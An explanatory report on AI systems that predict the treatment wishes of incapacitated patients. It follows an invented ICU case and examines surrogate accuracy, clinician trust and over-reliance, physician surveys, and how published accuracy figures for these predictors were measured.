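# Clinician Trust in AI Descriptions of Patient Wishes: The Effects of Stated and Observed Accuracy

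## How AI systems describe the wishes of patients who cannot speak

Patient preference prediction uses an algorithm to estimate which medical treatment a person would choose if illness or injury had not left them unable to decide. The idea dates from 2007 and was first meant to help the relatives who usually decide in such cases. More recent proposals use large language models, which are AI systems that generate text. The output can be a probability, a recommendation, or a passage in the patient's own voice, each of which this report calls an *AI description of wishes*. A physician who receives one has to decide how far to rely on it, usually without being able to ask the patient whether it is right.

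In an invented case, Mrs. Doyle, who is 74, has spent nine days in intensive care with pneumonia, unconscious under sedation and on a ventilator. Now her kidneys have failed. The physician on duty must decide today whether to start dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, and whether staff should attempt resuscitation if her heart stops. Mrs. Doyle left no written instructions. Her son thinks she would want treatment but admits that they never discussed it. The bedside screen shows an AI system's prediction that there is a 75% probability she would decline dialysis. Smaller type underneath states that the system was correct 85% of the time in earlier tests.

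### Who decides for the patient

A patient lacks decision-making capacity when she cannot understand and weigh a choice about her treatment well enough to make it. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies estimating that a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack capacity when an important decision must be made. *I Wish I Knew*, a paper on how well older adults know their partners' end-of-life preferences, reports that most deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life support, yet very few patients there can take part in that decision.

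Funer and Hempeler set out a widely accepted order in clinical ethics for making decisions for patients who cannot speak for themselves. Wishes the patient expressed while capable come first, ideally in an *advance directive*, a document that records which treatments she would accept or who should decide for her. Most people never write one, and many directives are too vague for the decision at hand. Without a directive, the decision rests on what the patient would presumably have wanted, judging by her values and past choices. If nobody knows anything about those, it rests on her best interests.

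Mrs. Doyle's case falls in the middle of that order, and her son is her *surrogate*, the person who decides for a patient without capacity. He should use *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as she would have if she were able, not according to his own view of dialysis or his wish to keep her alive. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) give a nearly identical example in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, in which a surrogate must say whether a comatose patient should have dialysis.

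People find it hard to predict what a patient would want. The usual estimate of their accuracy comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review that pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In each study, patients who could still speak said what they would want in imagined situations, such as whether they would want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped while they were in a coma after a stroke. Surrogates, questioned separately, predicted the patients' answers and were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin. Earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy either, though there are exceptions. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review that found a median agreement of 71% and a range from 33% to 100%, includes a 1994 study by Sulmasy in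 which prior discussion was associated with markedly higher accuracy.

The 68% is an average over easy and hard questions, all hypothetical. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates making real decisions do worse, because they are grieving and have to take in unfamiliar medical facts. They also report that several studies found physicians less accurate than surrogates at predicting what patients want. So Mrs. Doyle's physician is probably a poorer judge of her wishes than her son is, and has little independent knowledge of them to check the AI's description against.

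People do not always recommend the treatment that a patient has clearly requested in writing. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (October 2026) described a survey in which 5,965 people read about imaginary patients and advised the patients' surrogates. When a patient's directive asked for life-sustaining treatment, respondents recommended it in 41.0% of cases if the patient had dementia and in 66.3% if the patient did not.

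### From data to output

The older kind of predictor, the *patient preference predictor* (P3 or PPP), estimates a patient's wishes from data about other people. Developers survey a large sample of the public, asking for details such as age, gender, education and religion, and which treatments respondents would want in a series of imagined medical situations. Software records which details are associated with which answers, and how strongly. A clinician enters the patient's characteristics and medical situation, and the program uses the answers of similar respondents to estimate the probability that a patient with those characteristics would want a treatment in that situation.

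Shalowitz and colleagues give the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. They argue that if the database showed that 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, the physician would have strong evidence that this man would refuse them too.

The program they could build in 2007 was much cruder. The polls they found didn't break down answers by personal characteristics, so the program used one rule for everybody. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it if the chance of permanently losing those abilities was above 99%. On the scenarios where a comparison was possible, this rule did about as well as surrogates. Mrs. Doyle has a fair chance of waking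 with her mind intact, so the rule predicts that she would want dialysis, as it would for anyone with her prognosis.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a more recent P3, which uses machine learning to find associations in the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing. It predicts only whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic details alone, another on data that a hospital record would probably contain, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted participants' wishes more accurately than the participants' own partners did.

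The *personalised preference predictor*, or P4, starts from material about the individual patient. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed it in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), partly to answer critics of the P3, who object that predicting from demographic groups ignores the patient's own values and her reasons for holding them. For Mrs. Doyle, it would work roughly as follows.

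1. With her earlier permission, or failing that her son's, developers collect text by and about her: emails, social media posts, the treatment decisions in her medical record, perhaps transcripts of talks with her family doctor. If she had filled in a questionnaire about her values while she was well, that would go in too. Her son's answers to questions about her could be added after she fell ill.
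2. They take a language model that has already learned from a vast body of general text and train it further on her material, a step called *fine-tuning*. The model keeps its general command of language, while its output shifts towards what is typical of her.
3. They can give some material more weight by repeating it. The model might pass over her medical record many times during training and over her shopping history once.
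4. A clinician or relative then asks the model what she would choose. Earp and colleagues want it to predict her treatment preference, how certain she would be of it, and also how she would want the decision made, including how much say her family should have.

The two methods can disagree about the same person. Earp and colleagues describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents dispute what she would have wanted. Data on similar young women might suggest that she would refuse further tube feeding, while her own writing might suggest that she would want it to continue. A P4 could detect such an unusual preference if her writing contained some trace of it. Many people have never written about dialysis, so the model has to infer their wishes from remarks on other subjects. When Earp and colleagues proposed the P4, they knew of none that anyone had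 built or tested. They were optimistic because language models could predict people's film ratings and survey answers, but they conceded that it is "no small leap" from there to decisions about life and death.

### Three forms of output

The line on Mrs. Doyle's screen is a probability, but the same system could show a recommendation instead, such as "Do not start dialysis." To turn a probability into a recommendation, someone must set a threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that she would decline dialysis, and suppose that wrongly withholding it is c times as bad as wrongly giving it. Withholding then does less expected harm only if c(1 − p) < p, which means p > c/(1 + c). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and at p = 75% the recommendation is to withhold. If wrongly withholding is four times as bad, the threshold is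 80%, and the same prediction leads to a recommendation to treat. A physician who sees only the recommendation cannot tell how the developers weighted the two mistakes, or whether they considered the weighting.

*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) argues that errors about do-not-resuscitate orders should be weighted unequally. A wrong recommendation against resuscitation can lead to the death of a patient who wanted to live, whereas clinicians and family can still review a decision to continue treatment. The paper's example output combines a recommendation for comfort care, citations of earlier notes in which the patient wished to avoid a ventilator, a 90% probability that the recommendation matches the patient's wishes, and an offer to show the evidence.

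The third form is text in the patient's voice. A P4 with Mrs. Doyle's emails might produce, "I drove Frank to that machine three days a week for two years. Don't put me on it." Most readers would find this more persuasive than "75%", but it gives the physician less of the information they need. It omits the probability, and the physician can't tell whether Frank's two years came from an email or the model made them up. Earp and colleagues warn that a language model's confident tone is independent of how likely its statement is to be true, so readers may rely on the statement more than they should. They suggest that a P4 should compute and display its uncertainty. Ahmad expects that within a decade families may talk with agents that imitate a patient's way of speaking, but doubts whether the stakes would ever justify it.

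How much any of these outputs matters also depends on the hospital's rules. According to Funer and Hempeler, Annette Rid and David Wendler, who worked out the P3 proposal in detail in 2014, foresaw three possible roles for it. It could be an aid to discussion, a weak default that holds unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that gives way only to compelling evidence that the prediction conflicts with the patient's values. Under a strong default, Mrs. Doyle's son would need such evidence to obtain dialysis for her.

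### What is in use

Hospitals have not adopted these systems. In March 2025, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues found that no working prototype for clinical practice existed (*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*). That October, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues wrote that no hospital or clinic had adopted a patient preference predictor in the 18 years since the first proposal (*Patient preference predictors revisited*). Ahmad reported the same that month. By March 2026, Funer and Hempeler could point only to first studies of technical feasibility.

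Ahmad attributes the delay in bringing predictors into use to ethical and technical limitations. Ferrario and colleagues blame the design, arguing that developers have treated the predictor as a substitute advance directive, with a few general preferences that are supposed to hold in every ward and at every stage of an illness. If they are right, improving the model's accuracy would not be enough to get predictors used.

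Some related tools have reached trials with people who can still speak for themselves. Northeastern University (2026) reported a pilot in which an AI voice assistant asked older emergency patients about their end-of-life wishes, and 49 of 55 completed the conversation. The assistant records wishes but does not predict them. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype agent that speaks up for a person's values in planning future care, in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. Evidence on how physicians would respond to a line like the one on Mrs. Doyle's screen therefore has to come from experiments and from AI tools that do other medical work.

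### Trust, reliance and accuracy

*Trust* is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a system under uncertainty, while *reliance* is the behaviour of acting on its output. Mrs. Doyle's physician may trust the predictor and still start dialysis because her son insists. Another physician may think poorly of the predictor and follow it anyway because hospital policy makes it the default.

If Mrs. Doyle would have accepted dialysis, a physician who withholds it because of the system's prediction shows *over-reliance*, which means following the system when it is wrong. If she would have refused, a physician who overrides the prediction and starts dialysis shows *under-reliance*, which means ignoring the system when it is right. Either mistake can happen even when the software has no fault. If its probabilities are accurate, about 25 of every 100 patients with a predicted 75% chance of refusing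 dialysis would have wanted it.

Two habits contribute to over-reliance. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. The son might find a letter in which his mother hopes that doctors will do everything to get her to her granddaughter's wedding, and the physician might read it but still follow the AI's prediction. *Complacency* is checking a system less because one believes it is reliable. A complacent physician doesn't ask the son to look for a letter or open the list of emails on which the prediction is based.

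The 85% in small type is a *stated accuracy*, the share of predictions that users are told the system got right in earlier tests. A tired reader could easily confuse it with the 75% above it, which is about Mrs. Doyle rather than the system's record over many people. *Observed accuracy* is the share of correct predictions that users see, or are shown, in their own cases. To observe it, they need the *ground truth*, the correct answer for each prediction. A physician who uses software to predict kidney failure gets the ground truth from blood tests within days. No such test exists for Mrs. Doyle's wishes. Earp and colleagues point out that nobody can know with certainty what an incapacitated patient would have chosen, so if the physician withholds dialysis and Mrs. Doyle dies, the prediction cannot be recorded as right or wrong.

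## Three views of how clinicians will use such a description

A physician who will never learn whether a prediction was right still has to decide how much weight to give it. Some writers on preference predictors expect clinicians to treat the description as one piece of evidence among several, while others expect them to defer to it. Surveys and interviews with physicians and relatives suggest that many of them would not use it.

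These views are all forecasts, and the literature contains little evidence to test them against. Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, reviewed 44 publications on the subject and found only one that drew on empirical research. They added that the debate had neglected how people and machines work together, a central topic in research on other clinical software.

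### Weighing it as one input

In 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues described a mild and a radical way to use a predictor. Clinicians could add its output to their discussion with the surrogate, who would still make the final decision, or they could consult it in place of the surrogate. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, developed the mild version. They made the predictor part of *shared decision-making*, in which clinicians and surrogates are jointly responsible for the choice. They would use it only when, as in Mrs. Doyle's case, it is unclear both what the patient would want and which treatment would be best for her.

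Rid and Wendler hoped that surrogates who saw the prediction would judge the patient's wishes more accurately and find the choice less of a burden. They also hoped that relatives would argue less, among themselves and with the staff, so that decisions would come sooner. These hopes depend on the predictor being more accurate than surrogates, which they thought likely based on preliminary data.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the same arrangement for the P4 in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They point out that physicians are seldom certain about anything, that they combine incomplete evidence with experience, intuition and colleagues' advice, and that a prediction would be one more thing to consider. The co-authors include Rid and Wendler, as well as Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, Inc.

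A P4 might also supply reasons that people can examine. In the review's example, the system reports an email that a man named John sent in June 1990 to his friend Jack, whose father could not communicate after a stroke. John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in such a state. John's physician can ask whether John ever took the remark back, and whether his present condition is like that of Jack's father. Earp and colleagues call such a reason relevant but not decisive.

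Critics such as Rzepiński and colleagues, whom the review quotes, want certainty, not just good evidence, that a decision will be consistent with the patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that no surrogate could meet that standard, and perhaps not even the patient. They would compare the predictor with the people who decide now, who are often wrong, and with what happens to patients who have nobody to decide for them. Wendler (2021), in *A Call for a Patient Preference Predictor*, had already observed that the reliance on families had stayed essentially unchanged for over 40 years, and asked whether it gives patients the care they would have chosen. On this reasoning, a critic of the line on Mrs. Doyle's screen would have to show that her son and her physician would decide better without it, not merely that it might be wrong.

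Researchers disagree about how much more accurate than a surrogate a predictor must be. Under the 2024 proposal, the P4 needed only to be "somewhat more accurate". Ballantyne and Style objected that this ignored the costs of data security, regulation and training, and the time people would spend creating a digital twin. Biller-Andorno and colleagues argued that a predictor must demonstrably outperform surrogates if clinicians are to use it to question surrogates' judgment or settle disputes among them. Earp and colleagues now concede that the necessary level of accuracy is not self-evident, and would welcome a formal cost-benefit analysis. They still think a P4 no more accurate than a surrogate could be worth having, because it would be fast, could include data from the patient's last few weeks, and might make surrogates feel that the decision does not rest on them alone.

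Their evidence that a P4 could do much better than surrogates is weaker than it looks. The Swiss predictor, which they cite as a preliminary success, reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%, against the usual 68% for surrogates. They also cite an experiment in which language models used interviews with 1,052 people to answer survey questions on their behalf, and they remark that "something like 85% accuracy" on treatment wishes would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% in that experiment means that the models matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a model with that score is right about 0.85 × 80% = 68% of the time, which is no better than a surrogate.

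Other critics worry about relationships at the bedside. Rahimzadeh suggests that surrogates who disagree with a prediction may feel they must do more to justify their view. Earp and colleagues answer that clinicians already expect relatives to give reasons for their views, and that a family could decline to look at the output unless the patient was known to want it used. Hospital policy would keep clinicians and surrogates responsible for the decision. Earp and colleagues also think disagreement could be useful. If Mrs. Doyle's son had to explain why he thinks she would accept dialysis, he might notice that he was speaking from his own fear of losing her. They admit that the conflict could also distress him.

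Riddle objects that if a P4 is valuable because it doesn't panic or reason badly under stress, clinicians would have to step aside for patients to get the benefit. Earp and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, since an aid can add value even if its users give up some of the benefits of full automation. Some lay people also want the AI only to advise. One participant in the prototype study by Sim and colleagues wanted it to leave emotion out and make a suggestion, and a person to decide. This might go wrong, though, because a physician who believes the software is free of emotion has a reason to rank its suggestion above the view of a grieving son.

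The proposal is hardest to apply to patients who have no relatives or friends to speak for them. Earp and colleagues think these patients might gain most from a P4, and they may be right. But a physician who knows nothing else about the patient's wishes cannot treat the prediction as "one input", because there is nothing to weigh it against.

Most of these replies are about how hospitals should introduce a predictor. They don't establish that clinicians would then use it as intended, and an anonymous reviewer of the 2026 paper doubted it. The reviewer wrote that even a fully voluntary P4 might make surrogates feel obliged to use it, especially when staff are distressed by care that seems to depart from the patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues accept this as a possible risk and propose starting with small, controlled studies that would record, among other things, whether people feel pressure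 to defer.

### Deferring to it

Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, think keeping a human in charge would make little difference. They grant, for the sake of argument, that developers could solve the technical problems and that surrogates would use the P4 only as an aid. But they argue that once its superior accuracy is established, it is unrealistic to suppose that surrogates "will ever be able and allowed" to disregard its predictions, so in practice the P4 would decide instead of the surrogate.

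They state this briefly, but the reasoning behind "allowed" is easy to reconstruct. If a system does a surrogate's job more accurately than people can, anyone who overrides it appears to prefer the less reliable method in a matter of life and death. That is awkward to explain to the rest of the family or an ethics committee, and even more awkward to explain in court.

Starke and Jox make this claim about surrogates, and Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) extend it to clinicians in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, an editorial about a patient much like Mrs. Doyle. Courts have given substituted judgment priority over best interests when there is evidence of what the patient would have chosen, so a clinical team might feel bound by a P4's output even if its developers described it as optional. The editorial adds that a team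 struggling with a painful choice may feel bound for a psychological reason, because the output looks like a direct, quantitative answer.

The patient in the editorial has a family who doubt that dialysis would help her. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues suppose that the algorithm favours dialysis, partly because of Facebook posts from three years ago. Her relatives may have watched her decline since then, and they know that she liked to appear happy to her friends. A team that treats the output as decisive would disregard the family's doubts and their knowledge of her.

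Greater accuracy doesn't by itself justify doing so. Take a yes-or-no treatment choice, and suppose that the predictor is right with probability a, the surrogate is right with probability b, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the predictor is

a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

Suppose a predictor and a surrogate sometimes disagree about whether a patient would want a treatment, and their errors are independent. If the predictor is right 85% of the time and the surrogate 68%, the predictor is right in 73% of their disagreements. With the Swiss predictor's accuracy of 70.6%, the figure is 53%, barely better than a coin toss. A physician would need a fairly good reason to overrule the first predictor, but an old letter from the patient ought to be enough to overrule the second. If clinicians defer as soon as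 they hear that a system is more accurate than relatives, they will defer to both.

The German physician survey described below cites an earlier study in which patients preferred their surrogate's prediction to the software's when the two conflicted. A hospital that took this preference seriously would have grounds for letting Mrs. Doyle's son overrule the software, whatever its accuracy figures. This weakens Starke and Jox's claim about whether people would be allowed to resist, but not their claim about whether people would feel able to.

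Starke and Jox also expect people to defer because these decisions are distressing, and here they include professionals. Kusterbeck, a journalist who interviewed Wendler and Earp, reports that surrogates feel responsible for the death if they stop treatment, and feel bad about what they put the patient through if they continue. Nobody can check the answer afterwards, so whoever decided has to live with the responsibility. Starke and Jox think surrogates, clinicians and even patients will be tempted to escape that responsibility by letting the machine decide, especially if developers describe the machine in human terms.

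Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, surveyed 400 German physicians and found that those who felt more stress in ethically difficult situations took a slightly more favourable view of preference prediction. The correlation was 0.10, too weak to predict much about any individual doctor's view. Stress had the same correlation with finding human ethics consultants useful, so the stressed physicians may simply have wanted help from any source.

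Some of them did foresee deference. In response to a survey question about risks, 55 physicians mentioned over-reliance, including by inexperienced colleagues. One wrote of "blind and unreflected trust in the program". Another feared that staff would assume the program was responsible and stop thinking about the patient for themselves. A third feared that a false sense of security would lead to conflicts of conscience later. Their warnings deserve some weight because these physicians know how wards work under pressure, but they were imagining a program that none of them had used.

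### Leaving it unused

The same survey is also the best available evidence that physicians might make little use of a predictor. Benzinger and colleagues recruited 200 anesthesiologists and 200 internists from an online panel, choosing these specialties because they often treat patients who lack capacity. Each respondent read a short vignette set a few years in the future. In it, the hospital's information system contains a program that uses clinical, demographic and personal details from the medical record to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. Doctors or the patient's representatives can use the prediction when there is no valid advance directive and the patient's preferences are largely unknown. The vignette included no information about the program's accuracy.

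Respondents then rated a series of statements on a five-point scale. They were hesitant about the program but did not reject it, and they welcomed it in some respects. Anesthesiologists and internists did not differ significantly. More than 70% of respondents fully agreed that they would want to understand and retrace the steps the algorithm took to reach its result, and those who cared most about this were somewhat less willing to accept the program.

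Their written comments show more clearly what bothered them. Of the 400 respondents, 394 gave a substantial answer to at least one open question about opportunities and risks.

| Opportunity or risk mentioned | Physicians |
|---|---|
| Faster decisions | 122 |
| More objectivity, less bias | 88 |
| Other benefits to the procedure | 50 |
| De-humanization of decisions | 146 |
| Over-reliance on the program | 55 |
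| Incorrect predictions | 46 |

De-humanization came up more than three times as often as incorrect predictions, and stating a higher accuracy addresses only the worry about errors. One physician objected that a decision based on demographic data "is precisely not an individual one", which would be just as true of a program that was right 95% of the time. Another wrote that irrational decisions are sometimes legitimate and that the program left no room for them.

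Benzinger and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to what physicians mean by autonomy. Some mean that the patient weighs the options and makes the decision herself, which neither a prediction nor a surrogate can do for her. Others mean that her care fits her preferences, and for them an accurate prediction is useful. Physicians who hold the first view could accept every claim about a predictor's accuracy and still see no point in consulting it.

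About 82% of respondents could also turn to ethics counselling at their hospitals, and they thought better of it than of the program. One said its main advantage was that the treatment team and relatives could pause, step back from pressures of time and money, and ask whether what they were doing was good and whether the patient would want it. Mrs. Doyle's physician, who must decide today, may not have time for that. Respondents mentioned speed most often as a benefit of the program, so clinicians might use it mainly in hurried cases, when they have the least opportunity to question it.

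The survey measured attitudes to an imaginary program, so it is not a reliable forecast of behaviour. A doctor who dislikes the idea may still follow the program at three in the morning. The online recruitment probably attracted physicians who were comfortable with technology, as Benzinger and colleagues acknowledge, so the profession could be more reluctant than the sample. But Earp and colleagues suggest that the fear of de-humanization may come from unfamiliarity with AI, in which case it could fade with use.

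Relatives may also set a prediction aside because they already feel sure. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who had made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Twenty-one supported using a predictor if it improved accuracy. Yet five said they did not need one because they knew what the patient wanted, and six said they did not need one because they decided according to the patient's best interests. One strong supporter, a man whose wife had had a stroke, thought a predictor might be "a good crutch" for surrogates who had never discussed the patient's wishes, but he had a good understanding of his wife's. Approval of the idea therefore seems to be weak evidence that a person would use it.

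Of the 26 participants, 24 held that the surrogate should decide whether and how to use a predictor. The sample was small, and clinicians at four urban American hospitals chose people they knew to be eligible, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But the confidence of these surrogates is a problem even if it is uncommon. Howard and colleagues note that even people who have known a patient for decades are often wrong about her treatment preferences, so relatives who dismiss a prediction may still need it. A physician who defers to a confident relative will also under-use the system, without having formed any opinion of it.

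### The facts that divide them

Each view could be right in some cases. A tired physician with no relative to consult might follow an AI description at night, then ignore one the next afternoon when a patient's daughter strongly objects. To predict which behavior will be common and how much harm it will do, we need to know several things about how people respond to these systems.

A physician can't give an accuracy figure of 85% its proper weight without knowing what the system was right about, and it isn't settled what the system should predict. Earp and colleagues agree with Schwan, another commentator, that a P4 should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen differently because, for example, she was terrified of needles. But the usual test compares predictions with the choices people state in imagined scenarios. That test would count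 a system as correct for predicting a needle-phobic patient's refusal, even if the treatment she refused fit her deeper values.

Starke and Jox's argument assumes that the system has been shown to be superior, so it implies that clinicians will rely on it more when they hear that it is very accurate. If the stated accuracy hardly affects them, any deference must come from something else, such as distress or a hospital rule, and developers could not overcome the German physicians' reluctance by publishing better results.

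Experience might correct physicians' mistaken first impressions of a preference predictor, but only if they find out which predictions were right. They usually don't, so an impression that was too trusting or too sceptical may persist.

For clinicians to weigh the description as hoped, they must also catch its errors, and their overall rate of agreement with the system does not measure whether they do. Suppose that a predictor is right in 85 cases out of 100 and a physician follows it in 85. The physician could have followed all 15 wrong predictions and overruled 15 right ones, even though the matching totals suggest good judgment. Experiments with diagnostic AI can distinguish good judgment from a coincidental match because researchers know the correct answers.

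Finally, the wording may influence people regardless of its accuracy. Starke and Jox warn that a fine-tuned language model could fall back on the opinions most common in its original training data while using the patient's phrasing. Mrs. Doyle's physician would read what most people think about dialysis in sentences that sound like Mrs. Doyle, and her son might well recognise her voice in them.

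## What a stated accuracy figure measures

The 85% on Mrs. Doyle's screen must come from people who were not in her condition, because someone had to be able to say whether each prediction was right. Earp and colleagues propose testing predictors the way researchers have tested surrogates, by comparing their predictions with competent people's answers about imagined situations. Published accuracy figures for AI preference prediction range from about 70% to 87%, but the tests differ too much to rank the systems by these figures.

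### One mark on a questionnaire

The Swiss predictor's 70.6% accuracy, reported in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, was measured against answers to a single survey question. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the respondent's answer. The data probably came from the 2019–20 round of the European ageing survey. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* (Vilpert, Meier and colleagues, 2023) gives the wording used in that round, which asked respondents to imagine that their heart or breathing had stopped and to mark whether they wished to be resuscitated. The question specified no illness or prognosis.

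Judging the score requires knowing how often a program could be right with no information about anybody. Of the 1,430 people whose answers Vilpert and colleagues analysed, 58.6% wanted resuscitation, so a program that answered "wants resuscitation" for everyone would have been right 58.6% of the time. If the share was similar among the predictor's 1,811 participants, the best model improved on that by about 12 percentage points, rather than the roughly 20 that a comparison with a coin toss would suggest.

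Some of that improvement probably comes from demographic patterns. Vilpert and colleagues found that, other things being equal, women were 11 points less likely than men to want resuscitation, and people over 75 were 20 points less likely than those aged 58 to 64. Residents of Italian-speaking Switzerland were 25 points more likely to want it than German speakers.

The researchers tested the models by *cross-validation*. They divided the participants into five groups, trained a model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been used for testing. This prevents a model from scoring well by memorising answers, but the test cases still come from the same survey as the training cases. The resulting figure estimates accuracy for people like these respondents, most of whom were in good health, and may not hold for patients in intensive care.

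All three models did better than the participants' partners. This seems like the comparison that matters most to a physician with a relative in the room, but it is hard to interpret because the partners could answer "I don't know" and the models always had to choose. In *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a Code & Cure podcast episode on the paper, the hosts recalled that about 800 participants had a partner in the study and that the partners were right about 58% of the time. If, for example, 464 of 800 partners were right and 120 answered "I don't know", and those answers counted as mistakes, the partners' accuracy would be 58% overall but 68% among those who made a prediction.

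One of the hosts, an emergency physician, objected that nobody can answer "I don't know" when a heart has stopped, which is a fair reason to count that answer as a failure. But physicians often have more time. If Mrs. Doyle's son admits he doesn't know, the physician has a reason to telephone her sister or her family doctor. A model that always has to choose gives no such signal unless it also shows its uncertainty.

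### Simulated patients

Two studies of GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, used *discrete choice experiments*, in which people repeatedly choose between two hypothetical treatments that differ in several features. Researchers use these choices to work out how much weight people give each feature.

*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues) tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from the real choices of people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient had answers to 48 questions about treatments that varied in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health and out-of-pocket cost. GPT-4 received 28 of a patient's answers and predicted the other 20. It was right 70.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

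The study describes this accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates, and the numbers are close, but the tasks were different. The surrogates behind the usual 68% figure predicted answers about resuscitation and similar treatments, without first seeing 28 of the patient's answers to questions of the same form. When GPT-4 had only five sample answers, its accuracy was 53%, barely above chance. It reached 64% with ten and then levelled off. It was also more accurate when the two treatments differed more conspicuously, and those are presumably the choices on which a physician would need the least help.

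*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a follow-up by the same team presented in May 2026, tested whether GPT-4 could predict the choices of patients with different preferences. The team used a study of kidney transplantation to generate 605 synthetic patients, who differed in how much weight they gave to the waiting time for a kidney and to how long it would work well or poorly. GPT-4 was given one, three or five of a patient's choices between two kidneys and predicted another. Its accuracy was 75.5% with one example, 78.2% with three and 80.0% with five.

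An accuracy of 75.5% after a single example suggests that much of the score reflects what most patients would choose, since one choice reveals little about a person. The 4.5 points gained by going from one example to five are better evidence that the model picked up individual preferences, though the two confidence intervals overlap. The score also depended on the prompts. GPT-4 at first made predictions for the wrong questions, and the team revised the prompts until this stopped, so a hospital with differently worded prompts could get a different accuracy.

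GPT-4's output also included a confidence score, which averaged about 79 out of 100 when the model had five examples. That average is close to its accuracy of 80%, but the match is weak evidence that the individual scores are useful. A model that gave a score of 79 for every patient would match just as well, and its scores wouldn't help a physician tell a safe prediction from a doubtful one. Physicians need *calibration*, which means that about 75% of the predictions given a probability of 75% turn out to be correct, and likewise for every other probability. The team lists calibration as one of the things that still need work.

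### Agreement after reading the answer

The highest figure, 86.7%, comes from the Singapore prototype that Sim and colleagues built on a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o. Fifteen people aged 41 to 68 told the system which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, beginning with a treatable illness and ending with a patient who has weeks to live and whose relatives disagree. In each, they recorded whether they would want resuscitation, read the system's recommendation and reasons, and said whether the recommendation fitted what they wanted. The 86.7% is the share of cases, 65 of 75, in which they said it did.

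In nine of those 65 cases, the system had recommended the opposite of what the participant had chosen moments earlier, so it matched the participant's first choice in only 56 of 75 cases, or 75%. Sim and colleagues call this unexpected and take it as a sign that the recommendations influenced people. Some participants may have reconsidered a hasty answer, and others may have been swayed by a well-written argument. In either case, the 86.7% measures persuasion as well as prediction. An incapacitated patient cannot read the system's reasons and be persuaded by them, so the 75% is more relevant to Mrs. Doyle.

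Even the 75% accuracy depended little on the personal information. The first two scenarios described patients with a better outlook, and the last three described advanced decline. Based on the decisions listed in the paper, predicting that every participant would choose resuscitation in the first two scenarios and refuse it in the last three would have matched 53 of the 75 first choices. The personalised system matched 56. With 15 participants, that difference could easily be chance, and a larger study might find a bigger one.

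These details are easily lost when the figure is repeated. The research team's public web page about its predictor project, National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, describes the 86.7% as agreement between participants and the system in an early prototype. It doesn't mention how many participants there were or that they had read the system's reasoning before they agreed.

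### From the answer to the wish

Even a system that matched every answer in its test would only have predicted people's answers, some of which rest on mistakes. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) used the same Swiss survey in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*. Respondents had also estimated how likely a 70-year-old was to leave hospital alive after resuscitation outside hospital. The true figure is below 8%. Only 9.3% of respondents chose the correct range, 0–25%, and they were 18 percentage points more likely than the others to refuse resuscitation for themselves. In earlier experiments, most people declined resuscitation after someone explained the odds.

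A predictor trained on this survey may learn which people overestimate how often resuscitation works, as well as which people want it. If a man ticked "yes" because he thought most people survive, the test would count a prediction of "yes" as correct, although he might have ticked "no" after a brief talk with a doctor. Meier and colleagues add that the question offered no alternative such as comfort care, so some respondents may have thought that refusing meant being abandoned.

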